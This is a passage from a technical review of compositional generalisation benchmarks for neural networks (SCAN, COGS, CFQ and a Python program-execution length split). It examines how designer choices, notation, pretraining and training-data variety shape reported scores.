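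Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, applied meta-learning to a standard transformer. For their comparison with people, they generated 100,000 training episodes from random grammars. For SCAN, they used a simpler procedure that shuffled the four verbs, "left" and "right", and the six actions, but kept the meanings of words such as "twice" and "after". The error rate was 0.22% on the "jump" split, 0.04% on the "around right" split, and 100% on the length split.

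The shuffling puts the word "jump" and the action JUMP into all kinds of commands before the test. If Patel and colleagues are right, this removes the obstacle that made the original split so hard. Lake acknowledged a similar limit in 2019, writing that his network's "variables" worked only with inputs and outputs familiar from its training episodes.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 random-grammar validation episodes used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training, if the names of words and colours are ignored. The 2014 split had the same weakness with renamed variables. Woydt and colleagues also ran the trained network ten times on each test question. In the worst episode it answered correctly 41% of the time, and it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice" although the examples distinguished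 them.

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, were the first of these groups to do well on SCAN's length split, and they did so without training a model. They prompted a large language model, code-davinci-002, with eight examples of how to split a command into parts and 14 of how to translate a command into actions. For "look around right thrice", the model translated "look right", then "look around right", then the whole command, with its earlier answers included in the prompt at each step.

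This method got 99.7% on the length split. With the same 14 translation examples but without splitting the commands, the model got 16.2%, so the examples alone were not enough. The model wrote its answers in a compact notation, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a script then expanded, though Zhou and colleagues showed that the model could do the expansion with similar accuracy. With splitting, the model made 13 errors. It treated "after" as "and" in seven of them and misapplied "twice" or "thrice" following "around" in the other six.

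### Who gets the credit

| | What the designers supplied | "Jump" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russin and colleagues | word translations that ignore context | 91.0% (median) | 15.2% |
| Lake | episodes with reassigned verbs | 99.95% | 16.6% |
| Lake and Baroni, 2023 | episodes with shuffled words and actions | 99.78% | 0% |
| Zhou and colleagues | examples of every rule and of how to split commands | about 99.7% | 99.7% |

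In Patel and colleagues' experiments, ordinary networks passed the "jump" test after a change in training data, so the original failure did not show that they are incapable of this kind of generalisation. Patel and colleagues also trained a transformer on 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN data. It did poorly on "jump" if all its weights could change in the second stage, but was nearly perfect if only the layers that represent words and actions could change. The network had apparently learned something reusable from the 50 verbs, which further training of all the weights damaged. For "jump", at least, the amount of variety in the training data made a large difference, although Griffiths and colleagues write that perfectly systematic training data do not lead to systematic generalisation.

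The training regime and its designer also deserve some credit. Shuffling verbs during training prepares a network for a test with a new verb, and a designer who knows the test can choose what to shuffle. The length column gives some indication of how much this matters, because none of the three trained networks in the table did well on a form of novelty that its main mechanism didn't help with. Lake and Baroni describe a similar limit, saying that their method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the individual questions are new.

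Building in a bias can be legitimate, because every learner needs some assumptions to go beyond its examples. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may also become more systematic through practice. But a benchmark result doesn't show that a network discovered the rules if its designer supplied them. Zhou and colleagues say their translation examples are "intended to fully cover the semantics of the SCAN commands". Their result is good evidence that the model can apply demonstrated rules to longer commands, but it is not evidence that the model inferred those rules from short ones.

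The review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) raises the further doubt that an ability so dependent on the prompt may be too fragile to count as genuine competence. But the gap between 16% and 99.7% also casts doubt on the low score, because a tester who had tried only the ordinary prompt would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

### From commands to programs

One LSTM scored 99.7%, 13.8% and 0.08% on three different train-test splits of the same 20,910 SCAN commands. Similarly, a high score on randomly split programs is poor evidence that a model can handle longer traces or new operations, even when the programs and rules are otherwise the same.

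A tester could build a programming version of the "jump" split by training a network on multiplication only in programs such as `print(3*4)`, then testing it on multiplication inside loops and conditions. Success would show that the network can put a new operation into familiar places, but it would be little evidence that the network can handle loops that run longer or nest more deeply than those in training. The 2023 transformer, for example, scored nearly perfectly on "jump" and zero on length. SCAN can't test deeper nesting, because its grammar never puts one "and" or "after" inside another. The later suites COGS and CFQ use richer sentences, which let researchers withhold whole structures as well as words.

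## COGS and CFQ: new sentence structures and a measure of how new they are

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a dataset of English sentences that includes the deeper nesting SCAN lacks. The network has to translate each sentence into a logical form, a formula that represents who did what to whom. Unlike SCAN's action sequences, these formulas contain variables, and the network has to use the same variable for the same thing throughout a formula.

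### Known words in new roles, and new structures

In COGS, "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes:

```
*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)
```

Each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, so x1 is the hedgehog, x2 is the eating and x4 is the cake. The agent does the eating, and the theme is what gets eaten. The star stands for "the".

Kim and Linzen generated 24,155 training examples and 3,000 in-distribution test sentences from one grammar. A separate generalisation set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of novelty.

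Eighteen of these are lexical, meaning that a known word takes a new role in a familiar structure. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical cases as learning to fill fixed templates.

The other three are structural, because the arrangement itself is new. In one, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but modify subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two involve deeper nesting. Training sentences have at most two levels, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and test sentences have three to twelve. An `if` inside a `while` would be a structural case for a network whose training programs had `if` only outside loops.

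| | In-distribution | Generalisation set |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96–99% | 35% |
| LSTM | 96–99% | 32% |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 96–99% | 16% |

Every network scored zero or close to it on the structural cases. Giving the networks 100 training examples of each withheld word instead of one helped considerably, but only on lexical cases.

Because all 21 cases count equally, a network that got every lexical case right and every structural case wrong would score 18/21, or 85.7%. A network can therefore have an overall COGS score in the low eighties and still fail completely on new structures.

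Deeper nesting also makes the output longer. The longest formula in training had 153 symbols, and the longest in the generalisation set had 480. In 90.3% of the errors on deeper nesting, the network stopped too early. Kim and Linzen nevertheless thought nesting caused difficulty beyond the added length. On in-distribution sentences whose formulas had more than 95 symbols, the LSTM got 68% right, compared with 2% on deeply nested phrases such as "the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor".

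### Thirty points from one training setting

Kim and Linzen used early stopping, which ends training when performance on validation examples stops improving. Their validation examples were in-distribution, and performance on those levels off long before performance on the generalisation set does. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, switched off early stopping in the original code, and the transformer's score rose from 35% to 65%. Changing the learning rate, the relative size of the word and position codes, and label smoothing raised it to 81%.

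In-distribution accuracy did not predict these generalisation results. Models using three different ways of scaling the word and position codes all scored 100% on in-distribution examples, but 62%, 78% and 80% on the generalisation set. In the original setup, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 lowered the generalisation score to 2.5%.

So the first transformer result greatly underestimated the architecture, at least on lexical cases. The new settings helped much less with new structures. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) trained a transformer without early stopping. That model also scored 81% overall, but only 0%, 0.4% and 8.4% on the three structural cases.

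### What the notation contributes

COGS is meant to test whether a network can work out the meanings of sentences, but it counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the expected answer in one notation. Wu and colleagues changed the notation while keeping the meanings.

In the COGS files, every variable consists of three symbols, such as `x`, `_` and `3`, and the first two are always the same. Removing those two raised the transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences where the object is a name that appears in training only by itself. Wu and colleagues suggest that frequency explains the gain. After a comma, `x` occurs 44,846 times in the training data and the most common name, "Emma", occurs 4,279 times, so a network may write `x` where a name belongs.

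The numbering of variables causes a bigger problem. Deeply nested sentences are long, so their formulas need position numbers that never occur in training, and the network's embeddings for those numbers are still random. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones, which supplied the missing numbers without adding deeper nesting. Both the LSTM and the transformer then scored far above the best previously published results on the two nesting cases, 25% and 35%. Much of the apparent failure on deeper nesting was therefore due to length and unfamiliar symbols.

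For the third structural case, Wu and colleagues tried several additions to the training data. They moved some objects to the front of the sentence, inserted "um" at random, and introduced phrases like "painting the spaceship" in both subjects and objects. These are the scores on sentences such as "The cake on the table burned":

| Addition to training | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
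| Objects at the front | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| Objects at the front, and "um" | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| "Painting the spaceship", with its own label in the formula | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| "Painting the spaceship", with the label used for "on the table" | 88.7% | 82.7% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that the failure came mostly from how COGS names variables. In the original data, phrases like "on the table" always appear with high position numbers, because objects come late in the sentence.

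Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, dispute this reading of the last two rows. With the shared label, "painting" behaves like one more preposition, so training now contains the supposedly new structure. Giving the phrase its own label makes it a new structure, which changes more than the notation. They repeated that experiment with the new phrases only in subjects, where the phrases still supply low position numbers. If numbering were the explanation, this should have worked just as well, but the transformer's accuracy fell from their figure of 32.0% for phrases in both positions to 0.2%.

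Wu and colleagues also proposed a revised benchmark, ReCOGS, which accepts any consistent renaming of the variables and any order of the terms. It replaces position numbers with random ones, which made the task harder. Scores rose significantly when the researchers restored the original numbering, so the notation had been helping the networks as well as hindering them. With the original numbering, a network can copy a word's position without tracking what each variable refers to.

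An earlier variant of COGS removed all variables, and networks scored much better on it. But its formula for "A zebra needs to walk" means that a zebra needs a zebra to walk, possibly a different one, so some of the improvement came from dropping a difficult part of the task.

### Words already met in pretraining

A split can keep "hedgehog" out of object position in the COGS training data, but it can't control the text on which a language model was pretrained. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) report that T5, a pretrained transformer, scored 82.9% on the COGS generalisation set, while a transformer trained only on COGS scored 56.1%. Some of the 27-point difference may arise because the withheld combinations appeared in T5's pretraining text.

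Kim, Linzen and Smolensky tested this in 2022 by replacing the critical words with invented strings, and the scores of pretrained models fell. Sun and colleagues extended the experiment to SCAN's "turn left" split and to GeoQuery, a set of questions for a geographic database. Their invented strings were either random letters or alternating consonants and vowels. The pretrained models again did drastically worse, while networks without pretraining did not.

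The drop may overstate the effect of familiar words, since a pretrained model might also have trouble with strings that don't look like words. Familiar words also can't explain the whole benefit of pretraining. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that pretraining only on non-English text, or only on program code, significantly improved results on SCAN and COGS, although both datasets are in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse.

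Pretraining helped little with the structural cases in the results Wu and colleagues collected. T5 got 97% on lexical cases, but 0% on subjects like "the cake on the table", 0% on deeper "that" clauses and 9% on deeper phrases. Such subjects are common in ordinary English, but training on ordinary English includes no practice in writing COGS formulas for them.

### CFQ and compound divergence

COGS specifies what is new in each test sentence but doesn't measure how new it is. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposed such a measure and introduced CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a dataset of 239,357 English questions. The network has to translate each question into a query for Freebase, a database of facts about films, people and companies.

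CFQ distinguishes atoms, the individual rules that generate a question and its query, from compounds, the combinations of those rules. In a good split, the training and test sets have nearly the same atoms in the same proportions, but very different compounds. For example, the training set might include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set might include "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?".

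The measure uses the Chernoff coefficient, which compares two frequency distributions. If p_k is the share of item k in training and q_k its share in the test, then:

C_α = Σ p_k^α × q_k^(1−α)

divergence = 1 − C_α

Identical distributions have a divergence of 0, and distributions with no items in common have a divergence of 1. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms, which treats training and test alike, and to 0.1 for compounds. The term p_k^0.1 is still 0.74 for a compound with a share of only 5%, but it is 0 for one that never occurs in training, so compound divergence depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all.

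Suppose that every program in a toy dataset has one control statement inside another, and that each is either a `while` or an `if`. We keep one test set and compare three training sets:

| | `while` in `while` | `if` in `if` | `if` in `while` | `while` in `if` | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% | |
| Training A | 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| Training B | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 0.15 |
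| Training C | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.87 |

For training B, the coefficient is

2 × 0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9 + 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9 ≈ 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847

so the divergence is about 0.15. For training C, the second term disappears and the coefficient is only 0.126. Removing the last few mixed programs matters far more than making them rare did. The atom divergence is 0 for all three, because half of the statements are always `while` and half are `if`.

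The compounds in CFQ can be much larger than pairs. To avoid double counting, Keysers and colleagues give little weight to a fragment that almost always occurs inside the same larger fragment. Their splitting procedure adds one question at a time to the training or test set, choosing each question to keep the two divergences close to their targets. They made three splits with maximum compound divergence (MCD), each with an atom divergence of 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.7.

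| | Random split | Mean of the MCD splits |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% |

Each network trained on about 96,000 questions. Across splits of varying difficulty, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test examples explained only 11% to 22%. CFQ was less sensitive to training details than COGS. Csordás and colleagues' changes raised the mean MCD score from 19% to 20%.

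Still, divergence is far from a complete measure of difficulty. The three MCD splits have almost the same compound divergence (0.69, 0.71 and 0.70), but a standard transformer trained by Csordás and colleagues scored 40%, 10% and 11% on them. Kim and Linzen also object that such a split need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. If a network failed after training on set C, we couldn't tell from the figure of 0.87 whether it had trouble with an `if` inside a `while`, a `while` inside an `if`, or both. A COGS-style test would show this by scoring each kind of nesting separately.

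Keysers and colleagues also disagree with Csordás and colleagues about how to choose a network's settings. Keysers and colleagues recommend using only a random split, because tuning on examples like those in the test prepares the network for one particular kind of novelty. Csordás and colleagues reply, in effect, that random splits can't distinguish good settings from bad ones when every network scores 100%. They recommend a validation set with its own, preferably easier, kind of novelty.

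### Whether the suites rank models alike

If these suites measure a single ability, a model that beats another on one should usually beat it on the rest. Sun and colleagues tested this with six models and 18 splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, a set of human-written database questions. They did not include CFQ, though they made some of the splits with its divergence method.

They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between two splits was 0.22. Without ties, this means that two splits rank a pair of models in the same order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7. Random variation between training runs explains part of the disagreement, but rankings from different runs on the same split had an average τ of 0.76.

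Using the same kind of split didn't make model rankings agree much better across datasets. Rankings on the length splits of COGS and SCAN had a τ of 0.01. BART, another pretrained transformer, got 78.6% on the COGS generalisation set but 0.4% on SCAN's "jump" split, where T5 got 95.0%. Rankings on the two datasets written by people agreed better, with an average τ of 0.54. Six models are few for such a comparison, but the results give no reason to expect a good COGS score to predict success on new program structures.

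### Rewards for whole answers

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) tested whether the usual training method is part of the problem. Ordinary fine-tuning uses teacher forcing to train a model one symbol at a time. Fu and Liu followed this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight complete answers to each training question and training makes the better ones more likely. One version rewarded only exact matches, and another gave partial credit for correct parts and a correct arrangement.

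They used two pretrained language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. The table gives the better of the two reward versions in each case.

| | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, with rewards | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 23.4% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 77.9% |
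| CFQ, mean of MCD splits | 81.1% | 83.9% | 78.7% | 80.8% |

The largest gain here, from below 20% on CFQ in 2019 to about 80%, was already there before the rewards. It came with much larger, pretrained models, so the doubts about pretraining apply to it. The COGS scores are all below 85.7%, so if Fu and Liu's 3,000 test sentences cover the 21 cases evenly, a model could reach any of these scores without getting any structural case right.

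Training with rewards mostly made the models more reliable at what they could already do. Fu and Liu drew ten answers per question from Llama and measured how often at least one was right. On SCAN's length split, the fine-tuned model succeeded on 23.8% of the commands, and the two versions trained with rewards succeeded on 23.8% and 24.4%. On the third CFQ split, all three scored between 83.3% and 83.6%. The SCAN figures are only slightly above the 19.8% that a network could get by joining stored phrases.

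### Variety in the training data

Moisio and colleagues offer a different explanation for the gap between lexical and structural cases, based on type diversity, their term for the number of ways to build a given type of expression. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase: a name, a simple phrase like "a cat", and a phrase like "a cat on a mat". A network therefore gets plenty of evidence that nouns are interchangeable but very little that noun phrases are.

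To test the idea, they added new kinds of noun phrase to COGS and measured a transformer's accuracy on subjects like "the cake on the table". No training set contained such subjects. Each row below also includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| COGS in a slightly different notation | 1.7% |
| + phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2% |
| + the same phrases as objects | 16.8% |
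| + adjectives | 26.0% |
| + relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| + plurals | 69.3% |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| + two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

Because the additions made the training set larger, the first row already includes 60% more sentences of the old kinds, which had made essentially no difference. The new tenses, which add no variety to noun phrases, changed the score by less than the variation between runs. Both controls support the claim that variety of the relevant type is what matters.

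The last step is weaker evidence because the artificial phrases bring the training data very close to the test. They have the form "the dog a2 a deck", where "a2" is a made-up word, and their formulas differ from those for "the dog on a deck" mainly in the label. But even without these phrases, the score rose from 1.7% to 73.3%.

Moisio and colleagues also generated 120 variants of SCAN, varying the number of verbs and the number of larger structures separately. Accuracy was around 0% to 3% with few alternatives of the relevant type and reached 60% to 90% with many. The pattern was much the same for lexical and structural cases. This is good evidence against the view that transformers are inherently worse at new structures, though SCAN's structures are simple and each added structure had its own marker word.

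The effect was smaller on SLOG, a 2023 extension of COGS devoted to structural cases. More varied training data and changes to the notation together raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. Moisio and colleagues left out four of SLOG's cases, three because they require variable names absent from training and one because transformers already solve it. Accuracy on one kind of shallower nesting rose from near zero to about 80%, but accuracy on subjects with relative clauses rose only from 0% to 1.8%.

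In the SCAN variants, adding new structures to training increased both atom and compound divergence, yet accuracy went up. This complicates the use of compound divergence, because Keysers and colleagues had found that accuracy falls as compound divergence rises. The toy programs show how this can happen. Suppose we replace half of training set C with programs that put a `for` inside a `while` or an `if`, or the other way round. Compound divergence from the unchanged test set rises slightly, from 0.87 to 0.88, but the network now has more evidence that different control statements can go inside one another.

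The two findings are compatible because Keysers and colleagues kept atom divergence at or below 0.02, whereas the added `for` statements raise it from 0 to 0.13. Keysers and colleagues changed which combinations were missing from the training data, while Moisio and colleagues changed how much a model could learn about the missing combinations from the rest of the data. A tester who withholds every `if` inside a `while` should therefore also report how many other kinds of statement occur inside loops in the training data.

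## The instruction-pointer network, 2020: training on short programs, testing on long ones

In 2020, Bieber and colleagues trained networks on Python programs of at most ten lines and tested them on programs of 20 to 100 lines. Both sets included loops and branches. They call this length split a strict test of whether a network has learned something about the language's semantics. The network they designed for the task, which imitates how an interpreter moves through a program, got 62.1% of the long programs right. An ordinary recurrent network that read the programs line by line got 32.0%.

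### The programs

Each program starts by setting a variable called v0 to a number from 0 to 999. Later statements add a single digit to v0, subtract one from it or multiply it by one. An `if` compares the last digit of v0 with another digit. A loop repeats its body up to nine times, with one of the variables v1 to v9 as its counter. This program is in the same style:

```
0  v0 = 52
1  v1 = 7
2  while v1 > 0:
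3      v1 -= 1
4      if v0 % 10 < 4:
5          v0 *= 3
6      v0 += 2
```

The loop makes seven passes, and v0 ends at 13,058. The network has to predict the remainder when v0 is divided by 1,000, which here is 58. Bieber and colleagues chose this target to study longer executions separately from larger numbers. The network picks one of 1,000 answers and gets no partial credit, so these scores don't have the problems of the character scores from 2014.

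The training set has 5 million programs. The test set has 4,500, with 500 at each length from 20 to 100 in steps of 10. In a second version of the task, Bieber and colleagues masked one randomly chosen statement in each program, excluding statements that direct control flow. The correct answer was still the output of the complete program. A similar problem arises when software searches for a program that meets a specification and has to evaluate unfinished candidates.

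### A soft instruction pointer

An interpreter keeps an instruction pointer, which marks the statement to run next. Bieber and colleagues built a version of this into their Instruction Pointer Attention Graph Neural Network (IPA-GNN). A graph neural network repeatedly passes information along links between nodes. Here the nodes are the program's statements, and the links come from its control-flow graph, which connects each statement to those that can run next. In the program above, line 2 links to line 3 and to the exit, and line 6 links back to line 2.

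For each statement n and step t, the network stores two things. The hidden state h(t,n) is a list of numbers that represents the variable state, assuming that execution has reached statement n. The soft instruction pointer p(t,n) is the probability that execution is there. At the start, all the probability is on line 0. Each step then has four parts:

```
State proposal:   a(t,n) = RNN( h(t-1,n), statement n )
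Branch decision:  b(t,n,·) = softmax( Dense( a(t,n) ) )
New pointer:      p(t,n) = Σ  p(t-1,m) × b(t,m,n)
New state:        h(t,n) = Σ  p(t-1,m) × b(t,m,n) × a(t,m)
```

1. A recurrent network, in this case an LSTM, combines the hidden state with the statement and proposes the state that results from running it.
2. If the statement has two possible successors, a further layer gives each a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A statement with a single successor gives it a probability of 1.
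3. Each statement receives probability from every statement m that links to it.
4. It receives their proposed states too, weighted in the same way.

The published equation for the new state has a(t,n) where a(t,m) appears above. But according to the accompanying text, each statement passes its own proposal to its successors, which requires a(t,m).

Take a program with one branch:

```
0  v0 = 31
1  if v0 % 10 < 5:
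2      v0 += 8
3  v0 *= 2
```

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to entering the branch and 0.1 to skipping it. The pointer then moves like this:

| | Line 0 | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After step 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After step 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

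In step 2, line 1 sends 0.9 times its proposed state to line 2 and 0.1 times the same state to line 3. If the network does the arithmetic correctly, the state at the exit mostly represents the correct answer, 78, with a small contribution from 62, the result of skipping line 2. A final layer scores all 1,000 possible answers rather than averaging the two numbers, so 78 can still get the highest score.

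Training needs these soft decisions because it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, which isn't possible when the network jumps to one branch. If every decision is 0 or 1, the IPA-GNN becomes a recurrent network that reads the statements along a single path. Bieber and colleagues found that their trained network often made all-or-nothing decisions.

The network uses the same weights for every statement and every step, so it can run for more steps than it did in training. It usually ran for 16 steps or fewer in training, but some test programs required well over 100.

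### Which part of the design mattered

Bieber and colleagues compared the IPA-GNN with a standard graph network, the gated graph neural network (GGNN), which passes information along the links in both directions. They also built two hybrids. NoControl runs statements like the IPA-GNN but passes information like the GGNN. NoExecute has the soft instruction pointer but replaces the recurrent network that runs each statement with the GGNN's state update.

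| | Runs statements with an RNN | Path through the program | Complete programs | One statement masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace RNN | yes | the true trace, supplied | 66.4% | not tested |
| IPA-GNN | yes | soft instruction pointer | 62.1% | 29.1% |
| NoExecute | no | soft instruction pointer | 50.7% | 20.7% |
| Line-by-line RNN | yes | top to bottom, once | 32.0% | 11.5% |
| NoControl | yes | all links, both directions | 28.1% | 8.1% |
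| GGNN | no | all links, both directions | 16.0% | 5.7% |

On complete programs, the pointer adds 34 or 35 points, depending on which pair of networks we compare, and running statements with a recurrent network adds 11 or 12. NoControl removes both the learned branch decisions and the restriction that information flows only forwards along the links, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

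The Trace RNN receives the exact sequence of statements that an interpreter would run, so it can't choose a wrong branch. It still got a third of the long programs wrong, and those errors must come from how it handles the values. The IPA-GNN had to find its own path, but it scored only four points lower overall and did better than the Trace RNN at some lengths.

On programs of the lengths used in training, the line-by-line RNN was almost as accurate as the IPA-GNN, so a random split would have hidden most of the difference between them. The line-by-line RNN reads each loop body only once. To get loops with several passes right, it must compute the combined effect of the passes in some other way, as the formula network does. Such methods evidently work well on short programs.

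Bieber and colleagues chose each network's settings using held-out programs of exactly ten lines, so they did not tune them on long programs. But they trained every network for only three passes through the data, which one of the paper's conference reviewers found strange. Longer training raised the transformer's score on COGS, so it might have changed the gaps in the table too.

### Programs with a missing statement

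The maximum achievable score is different for masked programs. There are 30 possible update statements for v0, since each of three operations can take any of ten digits. Three of them (`v0 += 0`, `v0 -= 0` and `v0 *= 1`) leave v0 unchanged. If the grammar chooses uniformly, a network that ignores the masked line will be right about 10% of the time when that line runs once and the result depends on it. No other single guess is generally better.

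A score of 29.1% therefore suggests that the masked statement often did not affect the program's result. Four randomly sampled programs printed by Bieber and colleagues fit this. The IPA-GNN solved all four when they were complete and three when one statement was masked. In two of those three, the masked statement is in a branch that the program never enters. In the third, it is `v0 *= 1`, which changes nothing. In the program it got wrong, the masked statement is `v0 -= 6` in a loop that runs twice, so it changes the answer by 12.

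Four programs are too few for an estimate, but the masked task seems to partly test whether the network can detect when a line doesn't matter. That requires following branches, which may be why the pointer helps here too.

### What the architecture supplies

The IPA-GNN doesn't have to learn from examples that execution returns to the condition after the last line of a loop's body, which is part of the semantics of `while`. A conventional program analyser computes the control-flow graph, which already contains the link from the end of the loop to its start. The graph also contains the link that skips the `else` part after the `if` part has run. The designers also split every statement into its indentation, operation, variable and operand, and a formula determines how many steps the network takes. The network still has to learn what the assignments do to v0 and the counters, and which of two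 links to follow at a condition.

This limits what we can conclude from success on new control-flow structures. An `if` inside three loops is new as text, but each statement in its graph still has at most two successors, as in training. Russin and colleagues' SCAN network had a comparable advantage because its design kept each word's translation independent of its neighbours.

The graph alone wasn't enough, since the GGNN received the same graph and scored half as much as the line-by-line RNN, which received none. *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, an article in The Gradient, describes a similar problem with networks trained to execute graph algorithms. Matching the architecture to the algorithm helped, but graph networks could still easily overfit by learning tricks that worked only on the training inputs.

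Bieber and colleagues point out that, with some setting of its weights, the IPA-GNN might generalise as an interpreter does if it could run for as many steps as it needed. This is a reason to choose the architecture and makes good results less surprising, but it isn't evidence that training found such weights.

Later work builds in even more of the interpreter. In *Neuro-Symbolic Execution of Generic Source Code* (2023), a parser handles all the syntax and determines which neural components run and in what order. The paper calls this an "invisible" structural prior. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) uses a shared network that executes one learned instruction at a time, so that it can handle program lengths not seen in training. Such designs may well be the best way to get reliable generalisation. But a good score can show only that the network learned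 the parts of the semantics its designers didn't supply, and these designs leave less for it to learn.

### What changes in the longer programs

The test programs use the same kinds of statement as the training programs, with the same digits, the same comparisons and at most nine passes per loop. Every `if` depends on the last digit of v0. The remainder of a sum, difference or product modulo 1000 depends only on the remainders of the numbers combined, so a network can keep only v0 modulo 1000 after each statement and still get every branch and every answer right.

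This makes the rules for v0 few enough to memorise. The 30 statements and 1,000 possible remainders give 30,000 cases, and the conditions add another 400 (four comparisons, ten digits to compare with and ten possible last digits). The 5 million training programs could cover these cases many times over. A network that stored every case and applied them in the right order would execute the programs perfectly, so the test can't distinguish memorising individual steps from learning arithmetic. The distinction may not matter much for this small language, but it would matter if someone took the result as evidence about programs with larger numbers.

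Several other things do change with length. A loop needs at least four lines: one to set the counter, the `while` line, one to reduce the counter and one more in the body. A ten-line program therefore has room for at most two loops, which can be nested. A 100-line program can nest loops more deeply, and then the network has to keep track of more counters at once and follow a much longer trace. Bieber and colleagues report accuracy by number of lines but not by nesting depth, trace length or number of active counters, so we can't tell which of these caused the errors.

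Reviewers of the paper by Bieber and colleagues also asked how realistic the generated programs are and whether renaming the variables would change the network's output. Renaming variables consistently does not change what a Python program does. But in every training program, v0 holds the result and the other variables count passes. A network could therefore learn to treat the name v0 specially, and the length split would not reveal it.

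### Multiplication by zero

A long program doesn't always require a long calculation. When `v0 *= 0` runs outside any loop or branch, v0 becomes 0 and nothing before that line can affect the answer. Bieber and colleagues' published grammar allows this statement, and we can estimate how often it would occur.

Suppose that the three operations are equally likely and so are the ten digits. Each statement that changes v0 then has a 1 in 30 chance of being `v0 *= 0`. If k different statements of this kind run, the chance that at least one of them resets v0 is 1 − (29/30)^k:

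| Statements that run | Chance of a reset |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 49% |
| 40 | 74% |

A 100-line program without loops or branches has a 29% chance of a reset in its last ten lines. A program with such a reset has the same answer as a program of training length that sets v0 to 0 and then runs at most nine statements. Control flow lowers the chance. In the four sampled programs, 15 of the 39 lines change v0 after it has been set. At that rate, the last ten lines would contain about four such statements, which gives a 13% chance of a reset, and some of those statements would be in branches that don't run.

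Resets also erase mistakes. Suppose a network always handles multiplication by 0 correctly and gets every other statement right 99% of the time. After 99 statements, it would have the right value 37% of the time without resets and about 78% of the time with resets at a rate of 1 in 30. Some other multiplications erase part of the earlier value. After `v0 *= 5`, for example, the final answer depends only on the earlier value of v0 modulo 200, so an error of 200 would disappear.

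These are estimates for an idealised generator. Bieber and colleagues don't give the probabilities in their grammar, and the actual generator may avoid multiplying by 0. None of the seven multiplications in the four sampled programs is by 0, but uniform choice would produce that result almost half the time, so the samples don't show whether the generator avoids it.

They also don't report the score a network would get by always giving the most common answer. This would be 0.1% if answers were spread evenly, but it is much higher if statements are chosen uniformly. Of the 30 possible statements, 18 add or subtract something other than 0, and one multiplies by 0. If the last of these 19 to run is the multiplication, v0 ends at 0. In long programs without loops or branches, answering 0 every time would be right at least 1 time in 19, or 5.3%. The GGNN's 5.7% on masked programs is barely above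 that.

No such baseline could account for 62.1%, and every network was tested on the same programs, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute scores. Even so, a network that follows control flow can benefit more from resets, because it can tell which ones run. As a simple check, testers could delete everything before the last ten lines of each test program, set v0 to an arbitrary number and see how often the correct answer stays the same. They could then report accuracy separately for the programs that depend on their earlier lines.

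### Seven passes in one

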